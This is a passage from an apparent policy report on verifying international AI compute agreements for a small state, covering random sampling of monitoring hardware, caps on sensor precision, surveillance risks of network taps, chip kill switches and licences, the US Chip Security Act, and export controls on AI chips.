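State C could improve its chances of finding a compromised device by ordering extras and choosing some at random for destructive examination. Suppose it ordered 25 and a laboratory took five apart. The laboratory would be certain to examine a compromised device if all 25 were compromised, but the chance would fall to about 71% if five were and 20% if only one was. At roughly $4,000 per FPGA, the five devices would cost $20,000, and the laboratory work would probably cost far more. State C should choose the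 sample itself, after delivery, so that the supplier can't keep compromised devices out of it. The examined devices shouldn't go back into service, because someone could have altered them in the laboratory.

Pooling orders works better. Aarne and Petrie recommend distributing devices among customers as randomly as possible, so that nobody can direct a compromised batch to a chosen buyer. Suppose 50 small states each need 20 devices and draw them by lot from a common stock of 1,000. If the supplier compromised 20 of the devices, the state it was targeting would have about a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one. The supplier would have to compromise around 200 to be almost certain of reaching that state.

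If each of the 50 states then gave one randomly chosen device to a shared laboratory, the laboratory would almost certainly receive at least one of the 200 compromised devices. Even if it recognised the sabotage in only one in ten of the compromised devices it examined, the chance of discovery would be about 64%, provided that its mistakes were independent.

The shared laboratory could be regional or belong to an international agency. UNMOVIC set up a network of reference laboratories to analyse samples so that it didn't depend on one government's results. An AI verification programme could send matching devices to laboratories in different countries and compare their findings. The laboratories would be valuable targets for spies, since a corrupted one could approve bad devices for 50 states at once. Small states should therefore avoid relying on a single laboratory, even one in their own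 region.

A trusted third state could examine devices for C or make one of the processors in a redundant pair, if it had a chip laboratory and little interest in C's secrets. But that state may depend on the supplier for its own chips, tools or military protection, and its engineers can be deceived. Two competent rivals checking each other are probably a better safeguard than a single trusted state. C would have to assume that the United States and China wouldn't spy on it together, which is easier to accept than the good faith of either one.

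Open designs would let C's universities take part even without a laboratory. Aarne and Petrie point to open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for security chips. A delivered chip may not match the published design, so physical sampling remains necessary. A published design can also have a flaw that nobody notices. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that designers justify every choice to reviewers from rival countries, and that independent security researchers receive randomly selected devices to attack.

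Buying ordinary commercial parts also offers protection. If an agency buys splitters and FPGAs through several distributors without saying what they are for, a manufacturer cannot easily tell which units to compromise. This works less well for specialised devices with few buyers. For state C, the strongest affordable combination is commercial parts wherever possible, a random draw from a pooled stock, and destructive examination in at least two laboratories.

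### Capping what the sensors can see

Equipment with no hidden functions can also reveal too much if it is too precise. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allowed its members to fly unarmed planes over one another's territory but limited the ground resolution of the planes' sensors, which is the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar.

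The treaty also required the sensors to be commercially available to all members. A country that joined therefore gained observation flights but no secret technology, and it could buy the same sensors to study them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites offered images at 25-centimetre resolution, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed.

Other rules ensured that the aircraft carried only what the parties had agreed. Planes could not collect electronic signals, or carry equipment for doing so, except as needed for flying and for the permitted sensors. A similar rule in Iraq would have prohibited the hidden antennas. Covers that could be removed only from outside the plane blocked the sensors on the way to and from the observation flight. All members could take part in certifying the sensors. The observed country could inspect the plane before the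 flight and put its own monitors on board.

The observed country could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself, in which case the visitors had the right to inspect its sensors. A country without a suitable plane could use another member's. State C could similarly have the right to choose monitoring taps from any certified supplier, and the verifier would inspect them before use.

An AI agreement could set a maximum precision for each instrument. Power meters could report hourly totals instead of frequent readings that show the pattern of the work. Cameras could have fixed lenses that cover doors and seals but not screens. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer*, Duelfer (2000) recalled that inspectors in Iraq in 1994 wanted to point a telephoto lens at a distant gate. The Iraqis objected that the camera would see outside the monitored site, and they solved the problem by moving the wall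 and the gate closer to the camera.

Limits on the precision of monitoring data should also keep the data from being used to plan attacks. State C has already declared the data centre's address, so hiding its location would achieve little. A saboteur or hacker would gain more from knowing which cables feed which servers, where the backup power is, or which software has known weaknesses. The verifier may need some of this information during installation, but inspectors could examine the plans on site and leave them there.

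The Open Skies treaty restricted what a single aerial image could show, but readings from AI verification equipment accumulate over months and years. The agreement should therefore limit how often instruments report and how long the verifier keeps the results. The verifier can keep hashes for years because they reveal almost nothing without the matching data, but it should delete detailed power readings after a set period.

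Lower precision also makes cheating easier. Hourly totals would hide much of the pattern that can reveal an undeclared workload, so the verifier would depend more on the taps. Negotiators could allow finer readings for a short period after an unexplained result, with the operator present.

### When the recipient does the spying

A network tap can also easily be used for wiretapping, because the traffic passing through it is readable. Police forces already use related equipment. Cankaya cites a passive probe that about 100 US service providers have installed for court-ordered interception. Governments may therefore treat exports of network taps as exports of interception equipment.

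The operator's archive of readable traffic would probably tempt a government more than the tap would. Without the agreement, the operator might have deleted much of that traffic. The archive would contain foreign companies' contracts and whatever C's citizens had typed into chatbots. A government that seized the drives could search them for the names of journalists or opposition politicians. It could also learn the plans of foreign tenants, an intelligence gain due entirely to the verification programme.

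European aid projects show how a supplier can neglect the risk that its equipment will be used for spying. In November 2022, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* examined a trust fund for migration and stability projects in 26 African countries. Privacy International and five other organisations had complained that the Commission was helping governments develop surveillance capabilities without first assessing the risk to human rights. In one of their examples, Niger received surveillance drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies mobile phones during a crackdown on activists.

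The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission could not show that it had assessed the risks properly. Her team reviewed 20 of the fund's actions. Only three of the planning documents clearly identified a specific human rights risk and proposed measures against it. Most of the risk sections dealt with logistics and the project's chances of success. The committee that approved projects could have as little as five working days to study a proposal. The team also found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

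The Commission replied that partner governments were mainly responsible for human rights and that it could suspend funding if they violated those rights. O'Reilly considered this inadequate, because suspension comes after the harm and apparently wasn't possible for transfers of technology. The Commission had also said that the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used the equipment once a project ended. O'Reilly suggested that future projects include a separate human rights assessment before approval. The decision did not rule on whether the transfers should have taken place or establish that Niger had misused the equipment. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, the Ombudsman opened two more inquiries in October 2022, into the EU's border agency and its diplomatic service.

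A programme for state C should do this assessment before it ships a tap. The assessors would ask who could order the operator to hand over records, whether a court has to approve, and who employs the guards. They would need to consult local lawyers and journalists as well as ministries. A verification programme has an advantage over the EU's projects because its inspectors return regularly and can look for misuse as well as cheating. The agreement has to make looking for misuse an explicit part of their job, or they may ignore an unauthorised wiretap.

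Technical limits can prevent some spying. A fixed-function tap can't search for names, and it shouldn't keep any traffic after hashing it. Splitters should have no spare outputs where someone could attach a recorder. The operator could encrypt the archive and keep the keys outside C, releasing only those needed for the sampled records. A government that seized the drives would then be unable to read them. The operator would have to guard the keys carefully, because it would fail the verifier's checks if it lost them. A shorter storage period would also reduce the danger, but it would give the verifier less time to re-examine old records with better software.

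These protections don't help against a government that can force the operator's local staff to copy traffic before it enters the archive. Such a government could do that without the verification equipment, so the programme wouldn't be adding the capability. If the assessors still expected serious abuse, the supplier could leave out the taps and rely on chip counts, power meters and visits. The verifier would then learn less about what the chips computed, and negotiators would have to decide whether that was acceptable for a cluster of 20,000 chips.

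State C can exercise its right to inspect the equipment without exposing tenants' data. C's technicians could open devices before installation and after removal, when the devices contain no tenant data. A device in use should stay sealed unless the operator and the verifier are both present. If C suspects a fault or a hidden transmitter, it can demand that the operator replace the device with a sealed spare and then send the suspect unit to the shared laboratory.

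## Keeping monitoring separate from the power to shut chips down

Equipment that leaks no information can still be dangerous if someone can use it to stop the chips. An enforcement function is any feature that lets someone restrict, slow or disable chips, such as an operating licence that expires. Verification-only equipment has no such feature and can only report. The difference matters most to a jurisdiction like state C, which would have to ask a few foreign companies to replace any chips that stopped working.

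### Three configurations of one device

The FlexHEG security processor could be built either way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places the processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, so that everything going to or from the chip passes through the processor. Its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, determines what it does with this access. Aarne and Petrie distinguish three configurations.

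In the verification-only configuration, owners can run whatever they like. A government may ask owners to prove what they ran, but the owners can refuse. Any pressure to answer comes from outside the device, such as the threat of sanctions. Nobody gains a new way to restrict state C, although suppliers keep the old ones. A chipmaker's home government could already deny C new chips, and proof of a violation would give it a reason to do so.

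With a ruleset, the device itself enforces rules that are the same for every user. A chip might stop a training run at 10²⁵ operations unless the model had passed a safety test. The rules have to change as AI changes, so the power lies with whoever can change them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, this is a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. All of them have to sign a new ruleset, which expires after perhaps three months. A device without a current ruleset locks down. To stop one approver from locking everyone's devices by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the old ruleset. But if there were only three approvers, two could still withhold their signatures to force concessions from the third.

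State C would almost certainly not be an approver. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small states could jointly act as one approver, which would give C a share of one signature. A state that makes chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing unrestricted ones. C cannot do this, so the approvers' rules would bind it for as long as it used the restricted chips.

Discretionary enforcement allows an authority to restrict particular users' chips. The usual method is an operating licence, a signed file the chip needs to keep working. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licence has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal, but can't forge a renewal. The issuer can therefore switch off a chip by not renewing its licence. Location restrictions work similarly. The chip stops unless a trusted server nearby answers it, so whoever runs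 the server can shut the chip down by refusing to answer.

Whichever government issued the licences would gain a new capability. A foreign government could shut down C's only large cluster, and C's own government would have the same power over the foreign cloud company and its customers.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which owners bind their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and can't back out early. Two states could make matching commitments and renew them before they expired. No outsider would gain control, provided that C was free to refuse, but a small state that needs chips may not have that freedom.

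The same hardware supports all these configurations, so a FlexHEG device is limited to verification only as long as its firmware is. Whoever can sign an update could add restrictions later. Even routine maintenance could restrict the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so. This is meant to keep security software current, but it would affect C in the same way as an expiring licence.

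### The argument for leaving out the switch

The simplest argument for verification-only equipment is that it creates no new power to restrict anyone, so there is no such power to steal or abuse. Aarne and Petrie also argue that it makes agreements more stable. If one party breaks a verification-only agreement, the others can stop complying at once, because their chips don't enforce it. If chips enforced a ruleset instead, a state could secretly find a way around the rules while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

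They illustrate this with a simple model of two rival powers. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth V, and losing it is worth nothing. A race ends in a catastrophe for both sides with probability c. If there is no catastrophe, the side that leaves the agreement first wins with probability w. Leaving pays only if:

V × (1 − c) × w > 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, V is 1.5 and c is 10%, so leaving is better than staying only if w is above 74%. If the other side notices quickly and responds, w stays close to 50%, and leaving is worth about 0.68. If a secret way around a ruleset raised w to 80%, leaving would be worth 1.08, slightly more than staying.

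The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If V is 2, leaving the agreement becomes worthwhile once w exceeds 56%, and a small head start might be enough to reach that level. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge can make agreements look more stable than they are.

Two further problems arise in state C. The argument assumes quick detection, but the verifier may not check a network tap's hashes until months later. C's cluster could reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, so the verifier would have to check some records every few days for the others to respond in time. C also isn't one of the two powers in the model. It can't answer a breach by racing. It can only withhold proof or remove the equipment, so it benefits from a quick response only if a larger party makes one.

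### The argument for including it

Verification-only equipment can't stop a party from suddenly leaving the agreement. All of that party's chips would still work, and it could immediately start the prohibited training runs. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could set off a very rapid and dangerous race. Even immediate detection would come too late if a few hours of cheating were enough to gain a decisive advantage, although in 2025 they did not find that scenario plausible.

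A government could also cheat without leaving, by reporting some chips as lost and running them in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this tactic the "missing chips problem". The excuse is believable only if some chips really do go missing. If C reported 400 of its 20,000 chips lost in transit, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 72 days and 10²⁵ in about two years at the speed assumed earlier. If the chips needed licences, the issuer could stop all 400 from working, wherever they were, by refusing to renew their licences. Licences would also work against criminals and terrorists, who are the least likely to care about sanctions.

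This is the best argument for licences, but they would place a heavy burden on C, because the issuer would need a switch in all 20,000 chips to disable 400 missing ones. For a cap of 10²⁵, frequent counts and a low tolerance for unexplained losses are better. The case for licences gets stronger as the cap falls, because fewer missing chips are enough to exceed the cap.

As a cruder last resort, inspectors can still have the electricity cut to chips that stay in a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can do this for a whole site from a single point. The circuit breakers are already there, so using them gives no distant government a new power. But someone in the building has to do it, and if C's government were the one cheating, it could keep the inspectors away from the breakers.

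Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include some form of remote off-switch. Four have kill switches: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, and the catalogue of mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart. Three, including Scher and Thiergart's, have licences built into firmware, which can also switch off a chip when they expire. The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues have neither. Inclusion isn't always a recommendation, because Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred measures for negotiators to choose from.

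### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the argument over kill switches has centred on a bill against chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Huizenga's office. Huizenga then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

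| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported AI chips need | Location verification | Any reliable way to show whether someone has diverted them, such as site audits, a company's attestations or location checks |
| Deadline after the Act becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Includes checking what chips compute and changing how illegally acquired chips function | Omits both, but includes any other suitable way to prevent unauthorised use |
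| After the study | The Commerce Department must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | The department may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the Act directs the department to require them |

Critics of the 2025 bill worried mainly about the study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, argued that research into "methods to modify the functionality" of smuggled chips could lead to a kill switch in every chip. Hospitals and infrastructure in the United States and allied countries run on the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the switch could disable them too. The group compared the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994.

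Supporters reply that checking a chip's location doesn't require control over it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that a software update could add a check accurate to about 50 miles, and that a chip in the wrong place would keep working normally. This is a good answer to the worry about location checks, but it doesn't address the one about the study.

The 2026 text partly deals with the study, dropping the passage about changing how chips function and adding a clause on mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Under the clause, the Act can't be read as ordering the department to require kill switches. This is weaker than the explicit ban the Action Fund describes, because the clause doesn't forbid chipmakers from building kill switches and leaves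 the department's powers under other laws intact. The department also keeps its discretion to require other mechanisms after the study, so the Act perhaps doesn't clearly prohibit officials from requiring a kill switch.

For a country like C, the effect on intelligence is more certain. The department may keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, while chips inside the United States are exempt. It may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so C could face stricter monitoring than a close US ally. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. For that, a treaty body would first need access to the record, which one government controls.

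As of 5 December 2026, the Act is close to becoming law but has not passed. The Senate's version of the defence bill contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Her sources expected the text within days and said the measure had changed little. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that the clause on kill switches has survived. Congress must then pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

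Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia, without waiting for the law, announced that it will require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of chips for US government audits. An operator in state C could therefore have to accept location tracking as a condition of its contract, whatever C's government had agreed with a verifier.

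### China's questions about the H20

The 2025 bill had consequences abroad before Congress voted on it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited the American calls for location tracking and claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation ("No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.") and argued that software features under the user's control are different from hardware backdoors.

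A proposal to track chips was enough to raise the suspicion that someone could also switch them off, whether or not the regulator believed the allegation. Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter because hidden circuits are so hard to find. China at least has its own chip laboratories and manufacturers, while State C would have only the company's word. That is a reason to choose equipment that can't reach the chips.

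### A test for hidden enforcement functions

A reviewer can check whether a monitoring device could also shut down AI chips, even without knowing what its designers intended. The reviewer lists every input the device accepts, including electricity, time signals and software updates. For each input, the reviewer asks what happens to the chips if the device fails, loses contact with the outside world or receives a hostile update. Finally, the reviewer finds out who holds the signing keys, the secret codes that make the device accept an update or a licence.

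The table applies the test to a passive tap on a fibre splitter, an inline tap such as the Secure Gateway Device, and a licence built into the chip.

| | Passive tap | Inline tap | On-chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copied light, electricity, configuration | All traffic, random numbers from both parties, a clock, electricity, configuration | Licences, firmware updates, a clock, signals from tamper sensors |
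| If it fails | Records stop, chips keep working | Customers lose contact with the chips | Chips may stop |
| If it loses contact | Chips keep working | Traffic may stop | Chips stop when the licence expires |
| After a hostile update | False or leaked records | Blocked, delayed or altered traffic | Disabled chips |
| Who holds the keys | Nobody, if the logic is fixed | Whoever can change the configuration | The licence issuer and the firmware's publisher |

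The passive tap passes on two conditions. First, the reviewer should check it for a hidden laser, as on a one-way link, because a splitter carries light in both directions and a laser in the tap could send light towards the operator's transmitter and perhaps disturb it. Second, the agreement needs checking, because if it requires the operator to stop work whenever the tap is offline, anyone who can break the tap can stop the data centre. A better rule would give the operator time to repair the tap while inspectors watched the site more closely.

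The inline tap does not keep monitoring separate from the power to shut chips down, although its designers wanted it only to clean up and record traffic. If its power supply burned out in state C and the nearest spare was two days away, the operator would lose nearly $8 million a day at Cankaya's revenue figure. A less obvious danger is that the device relies on the verifier for some of the random numbers it writes into packet headers. If the verifier stopped sending its share, the device might have nothing to write and hold back the traffic. The verifier could then cut off the data centre without sending any command, much as a licence issuer can by not renewing a licence.

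The emergency bypass suggested earlier would open a gap in the monitoring, and a 100-gigabit link can carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds. One solution is to put a passive tap on the bypass, so that the verifier still receives hashes of everything that leaves and loses only the protection against messages hidden in headers and timing. If the verifier's random numbers run out, the device should also switch to using only the operator's and alert both sides.

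The on-chip licence is designed to shut the chip down when it expires, so the reviewer needs to find out who could use it to shut the chip down deliberately and what could trigger it by accident. For example, a fault in the chip's clock could make a valid licence appear to have expired. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional response to tampering that destroys the chip by blowing tiny fuses. They keep this mechanism separate from the main processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but a careless technician might still set it off, and C couldn't make a replacement.

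Sharing the keys can limit abuse. Suppose that n governments hold keys and a licence needs k of their signatures. The number of governments that must refuse in order to shut down the chips is:

n − k + 1

If a licence needs signatures from all three governments, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing to sign, whereas if one signature is enough, all three have to refuse. Updates need the opposite arrangement, because a hostile update can go through only if every required signer cooperates. The safest combination for a recipient is therefore a licence that any one government can renew and an update that all three must sign. Aarne and Petrie point out that easy renewal could let one government secretly keep old software running on its own chips after everyone had agreed to stricter rules.

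State C could also ask for a key of its own. If one signature were enough to renew its licences, C could always renew them itself, and no foreign government could use them to shut down its chips. But the licences would no longer stop C's government from cheating, which is their purpose.

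## Setting the terms of transfer: export licences, ownership and access to readings

A monitoring device may need an export licence even if it cannot control the chips. Export licences usually set conditions on who may use the goods and where. The supplier and state C also have to agree on who owns the equipment and who may read its output. Those terms largely determine whether C takes part in the verification or only houses the equipment.

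### Classifying the shipment

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists for weapons and for dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Each member still issues its own licences. The EU and the United States include the shared dual-use list in their own lists under nearly identical entry numbers, and both add items the group has not agreed on.

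| Part of state C's shipment | Entry to check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters, seals, ordinary cameras | None specific | No licence for most destinations |
| FPGAs in the taps | 3A001.a.7 | Depends on the chip's data rate |
| Hashing and digital signatures | 5A002 | Outside the entry |
| Encryption of the operator's archive | 5A002 | Inside, though exemptions for commercial products often apply |
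| Intrusion-detecting cables, enclosures that block radio signals | 5A003 | Possibly inside |
| Complete hash-only tap | 5A001.j | Outside the entry |
| AI chips and servers | US entries 3A090 and 4A090 | Inside; the need for a licence depends on destination and user |

The FPGA entry covers, among others, chips whose transceivers can together send 500 gigabits a second or more in one direction. An FPGA for a 400-gigabit link could easily exceed that, since sixteen transceivers at 32 gigabits a second make 512. Putting the chip inside a tap may not exempt it. Under a general rule in the Wassenaar and EU lists, a control still applies if the controlled part is the main element of a product and a buyer could feasibly remove it for other uses. In a hashing tap, the FPGA is nearly the whole device. The programme could use more, slower FPGAs instead, but the guards would then have more devices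 to watch.

The encryption entry is aimed at cryptography that keeps data secret. It excludes authentication, digital signatures and data integrity, which are the functions that hashes and signed location checks provide. Entry 5A003, which is easier to overlook, includes equipment designed to suppress stray signals beyond what normal safety and interference standards require, so the metal enclosures that C might demand as protection against hidden transmitters could need a licence.

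A network tap most resembles the goods in 5A001.j, the entry for internet surveillance systems that Wassenaar members added in 2013. The entry covers a system only if it meets all of its conditions. The system must work on a carrier-class network, such as a national backbone, analyse traffic at the application level, extract selected metadata and content, and index what it extracts. It must also be specially designed to search for individuals by details such as a name or email address, and to map a person's or group's contacts. A tap that hashes packets without interpreting them fails nearly all of these conditions, so the entry does not cover it.

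The classification could change if the supplier bundled the tap with software for searching the operator's archive of readable traffic. The EU can also require a licence for unlisted surveillance equipment if it might be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and the United States controls devices for surreptitious interception. A tap that everyone knows about and that keeps no traffic should fall outside both controls, but a licensing officer may ask what else its FPGA could do. The supplier should therefore lock the configuration before asking its government for a written classification.

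AI chips are much more likely to need a licence. The Wassenaar list has no entry written for them, and its entry for powerful computers counts 64-bit calculations, which scientists use in simulations, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. But in 2022 the United States created entries 3A090 and 4A090 for AI chips and the computers that contain them. These entries use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category begins. The server CPUs considered earlier for re-running records have a TPP of around 500 each. A programme that re-ran records only on CPUs would avoid these entries as well as the military risk.

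### The American rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of US export controls, has extended those controls to cover renting out chips as well as shipping them. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The total can come from one site or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

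Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. State B's 500 chips are too few to reach that alone, but state C's operator would reach it by renting less than 4% of its cluster to Chinese customers.

The rule has no entry for taps, cameras or seals, but it matters for the evaluation environment because the licence requirement depends on what the data centre does. On a plain reading, a rack of AI chips for re-running records would need a licence if it was going to a building with large Chinese customers, even if those customers never touched the rack. AI chips would therefore be hardest to bring into some of the sites that the parties most want to check. Building the rack in a neutral country wouldn't avoid this, because the rule also covers foreign-made products that contain the chips, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out, and the usual allowance for small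 amounts of American content doesn't apply.

Using chips already on site, the remedy that suited C best, avoids a new shipment but may still fall under the rule. Installed chips can need new authorisation when their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppose the agreement lets a Chinese team run one of the evaluation clusters. A cluster of 80 H100s comes to about 1.3 million TPP, well below the rule's threshold, but one of 800 comes to about 12.8 million, just above it. The rule refers to companies, so a team of government inspectors may fall outside it. But an older requirement, which BIS confirmed in guidance in May 2026, has no such threshold. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to entities headquartered in China, wherever those entities are located. American negotiators would have to obtain an exemption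 for inspectors before promising China a cluster of its own.

Licence requirements also depend on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, and the Commerce Department can add countries to this list. Officials will consider how effective the destination's own export controls are, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A low-capacity state's controls are likely to be judged weak. If C joined the list, an American cloud company could import thousands of chips more easily than an international inspection agency could import eighty, because the company would not need a licence.

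The data centre also has to show who its customers are. If it doesn't, the exporter has to assume the worst about them. The customer register and billing records in state C's package would supply this information, which gives the operator a commercial reason to cooperate. Using the same records for both purposes also creates a temptation to enforce one party's export law through a treaty, so C should decide in advance whether it will allow that.

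The rule may not remain in its present form. The public can comment until January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency has the legal authority to impose all of it. The agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill the agency supported to extend its powers.

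Other inspectors already have a better solution, a US export licence exception known as GOV that covers equipment for nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* notes that the United Arab Emirates gained wider use of this exception in July 2026. A similar exception for an AI inspection agency would let it ship equipment and spares without a separate application for each shipment.

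### China's draft controls

China's proposal of 16 October 2026 covers know-how but mostly not finished goods. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, but the commerce ministry said it does not cover products made with them. The draft would therefore not require a Chinese company to get a licence to ship a finished tap to state C. Sharing the device's design so that C's laboratory could compare it with the delivered chip is more likely to count as a technology export. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, the restricted items include design techniques for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which manufacturers place circuits side by side on a shared base or stack them. A simple hashing circuit is not such a chip. The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain, so a supplier could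 publish its design before sharing it.

Re-execution is a bigger problem, because the evaluation environment needs a copy of the model. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the weights of models that cross any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on some measure. Deploying such a model overseas counts as an export, although the government may license it automatically if the Chinese provider owns the computers, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An evaluation room inside the provider's own data centre might qualify for automatic licensing, but sending the weights to a neutral data centre in another country probably would not.

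The draft is not yet law, but exporters have had to register planned transfers of the listed technologies since the day it was published. The ministry also promised easier exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. C might get Chinese equipment more quickly by joining, but if supply depended on membership of one power's organisation, the equipment would look less neutral to the other power.

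The two export licensing regimes together complicate the plan to have rival suppliers check each other. If a device needs one processor from each bloc, either government can hold up the shipment by delaying its licence. The agreement should therefore require both governments to decide on licences by a fixed date, and the programme should stockpile approved devices before any state needs them.

### Who owns the equipment

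A gift is the simplest arrangement. C would own the devices and could open or repair them without asking permission. It would also have to pay for their upkeep, and it could sell them unless the export licence prohibited it. Gifts suit splitters, perimeter cameras and power meters because nobody would gain much by reselling them.

Under a loan, the supplier still owns the equipment and can demand it back. That is useful for a rack of AI chips, but it gives the supplier leverage over C. If C's operator can buy chips only while verifiers confirm that it complies, the supplier can stop the purchases by recalling the taps. A loan agreement therefore needs a long notice period for recalls, and a recall should never count as a breach by C.

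If an international body owns the equipment, no single state has this hold. The IAEA, for example, owns most of the cameras and seals that its inspectors install in nuclear plants. Under its agreement on privileges and immunities, member states accept that its property is immune from search and confiscation. For AI equipment, the agreement would have to let C examine the devices despite this immunity.

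Owning equipment doesn't guarantee access to its readings. From February 2021 Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. The agency still owned the cameras, but it had lost the continuous record that made them useful.

Under shared use, two inspectorates rely on the same device. The IAEA does this with Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, and with a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina. Each inspectorate has to be able to authenticate the data and reach its own conclusions. Sharing saves money and reduces the number of devices installed, but a hidden flaw in a shared device misleads both inspectorates.

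The network that monitors the nuclear test ban follows another model, in which host states own and operate the facilities. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries, which monitor for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions or analyse the air for radioactive particles and gases. An international secretariat in Vienna has authority over the network, and the test-ban organisation pays most of the cost. The stations sign their data digitally so that the secretariat can detect alterations.

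Host ownership works for seismometers partly because several stations record the same earthquake. If one country falsified its readings, they would not match those from stations elsewhere. State C's taps lack this check because no other device records the same traffic. A host can also stop transmitting. After an explosion at a Russian naval test range in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally correct because the treaty has not entered into force.

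For state C, mixed ownership makes the most sense. C could own the perimeter cameras and the electricity meters, while an international agency owned the taps, the seals and the small trusted computers. The operator would keep the archive and all the AI chips.

### Who may read the output

The IAEA keeps its inspection data confidential because they contain industrial secrets, and gives other member states mainly its conclusions. The test-ban organisation makes all its data available to every member state, both the raw signals and its own analysis. Its secretariat lists and describes events, but the states judge for themselves whether one was a nuclear explosion.

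Raw data are of little use to a country that can't analyse them, so the test-ban organisation helps poorer states set up national data centres. It donates computers, provides a free software package called "NDC in a box", trains analysts, and pays for some experts from developing countries to attend technical meetings. It also publishes reviewed bulletins of events, so a country with only one or two seismologists can start from these and examine the events that concern it.

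Neither model fits AI data on its own. Publishing customers' contracts is out of the question, but a bare verdict from someone else's inspectors is exactly what a distrustful state doesn't want. Hash commitments allow a compromise, because their holder can demand an honest check without being able to read anything. The hashes could go to every party, as test-ban data do, while the readable traffic stayed more closely guarded than IAEA data. One way to divide access for state C would be:

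| | C's regulator | Operator | Supplier | Verifier | Other parties |
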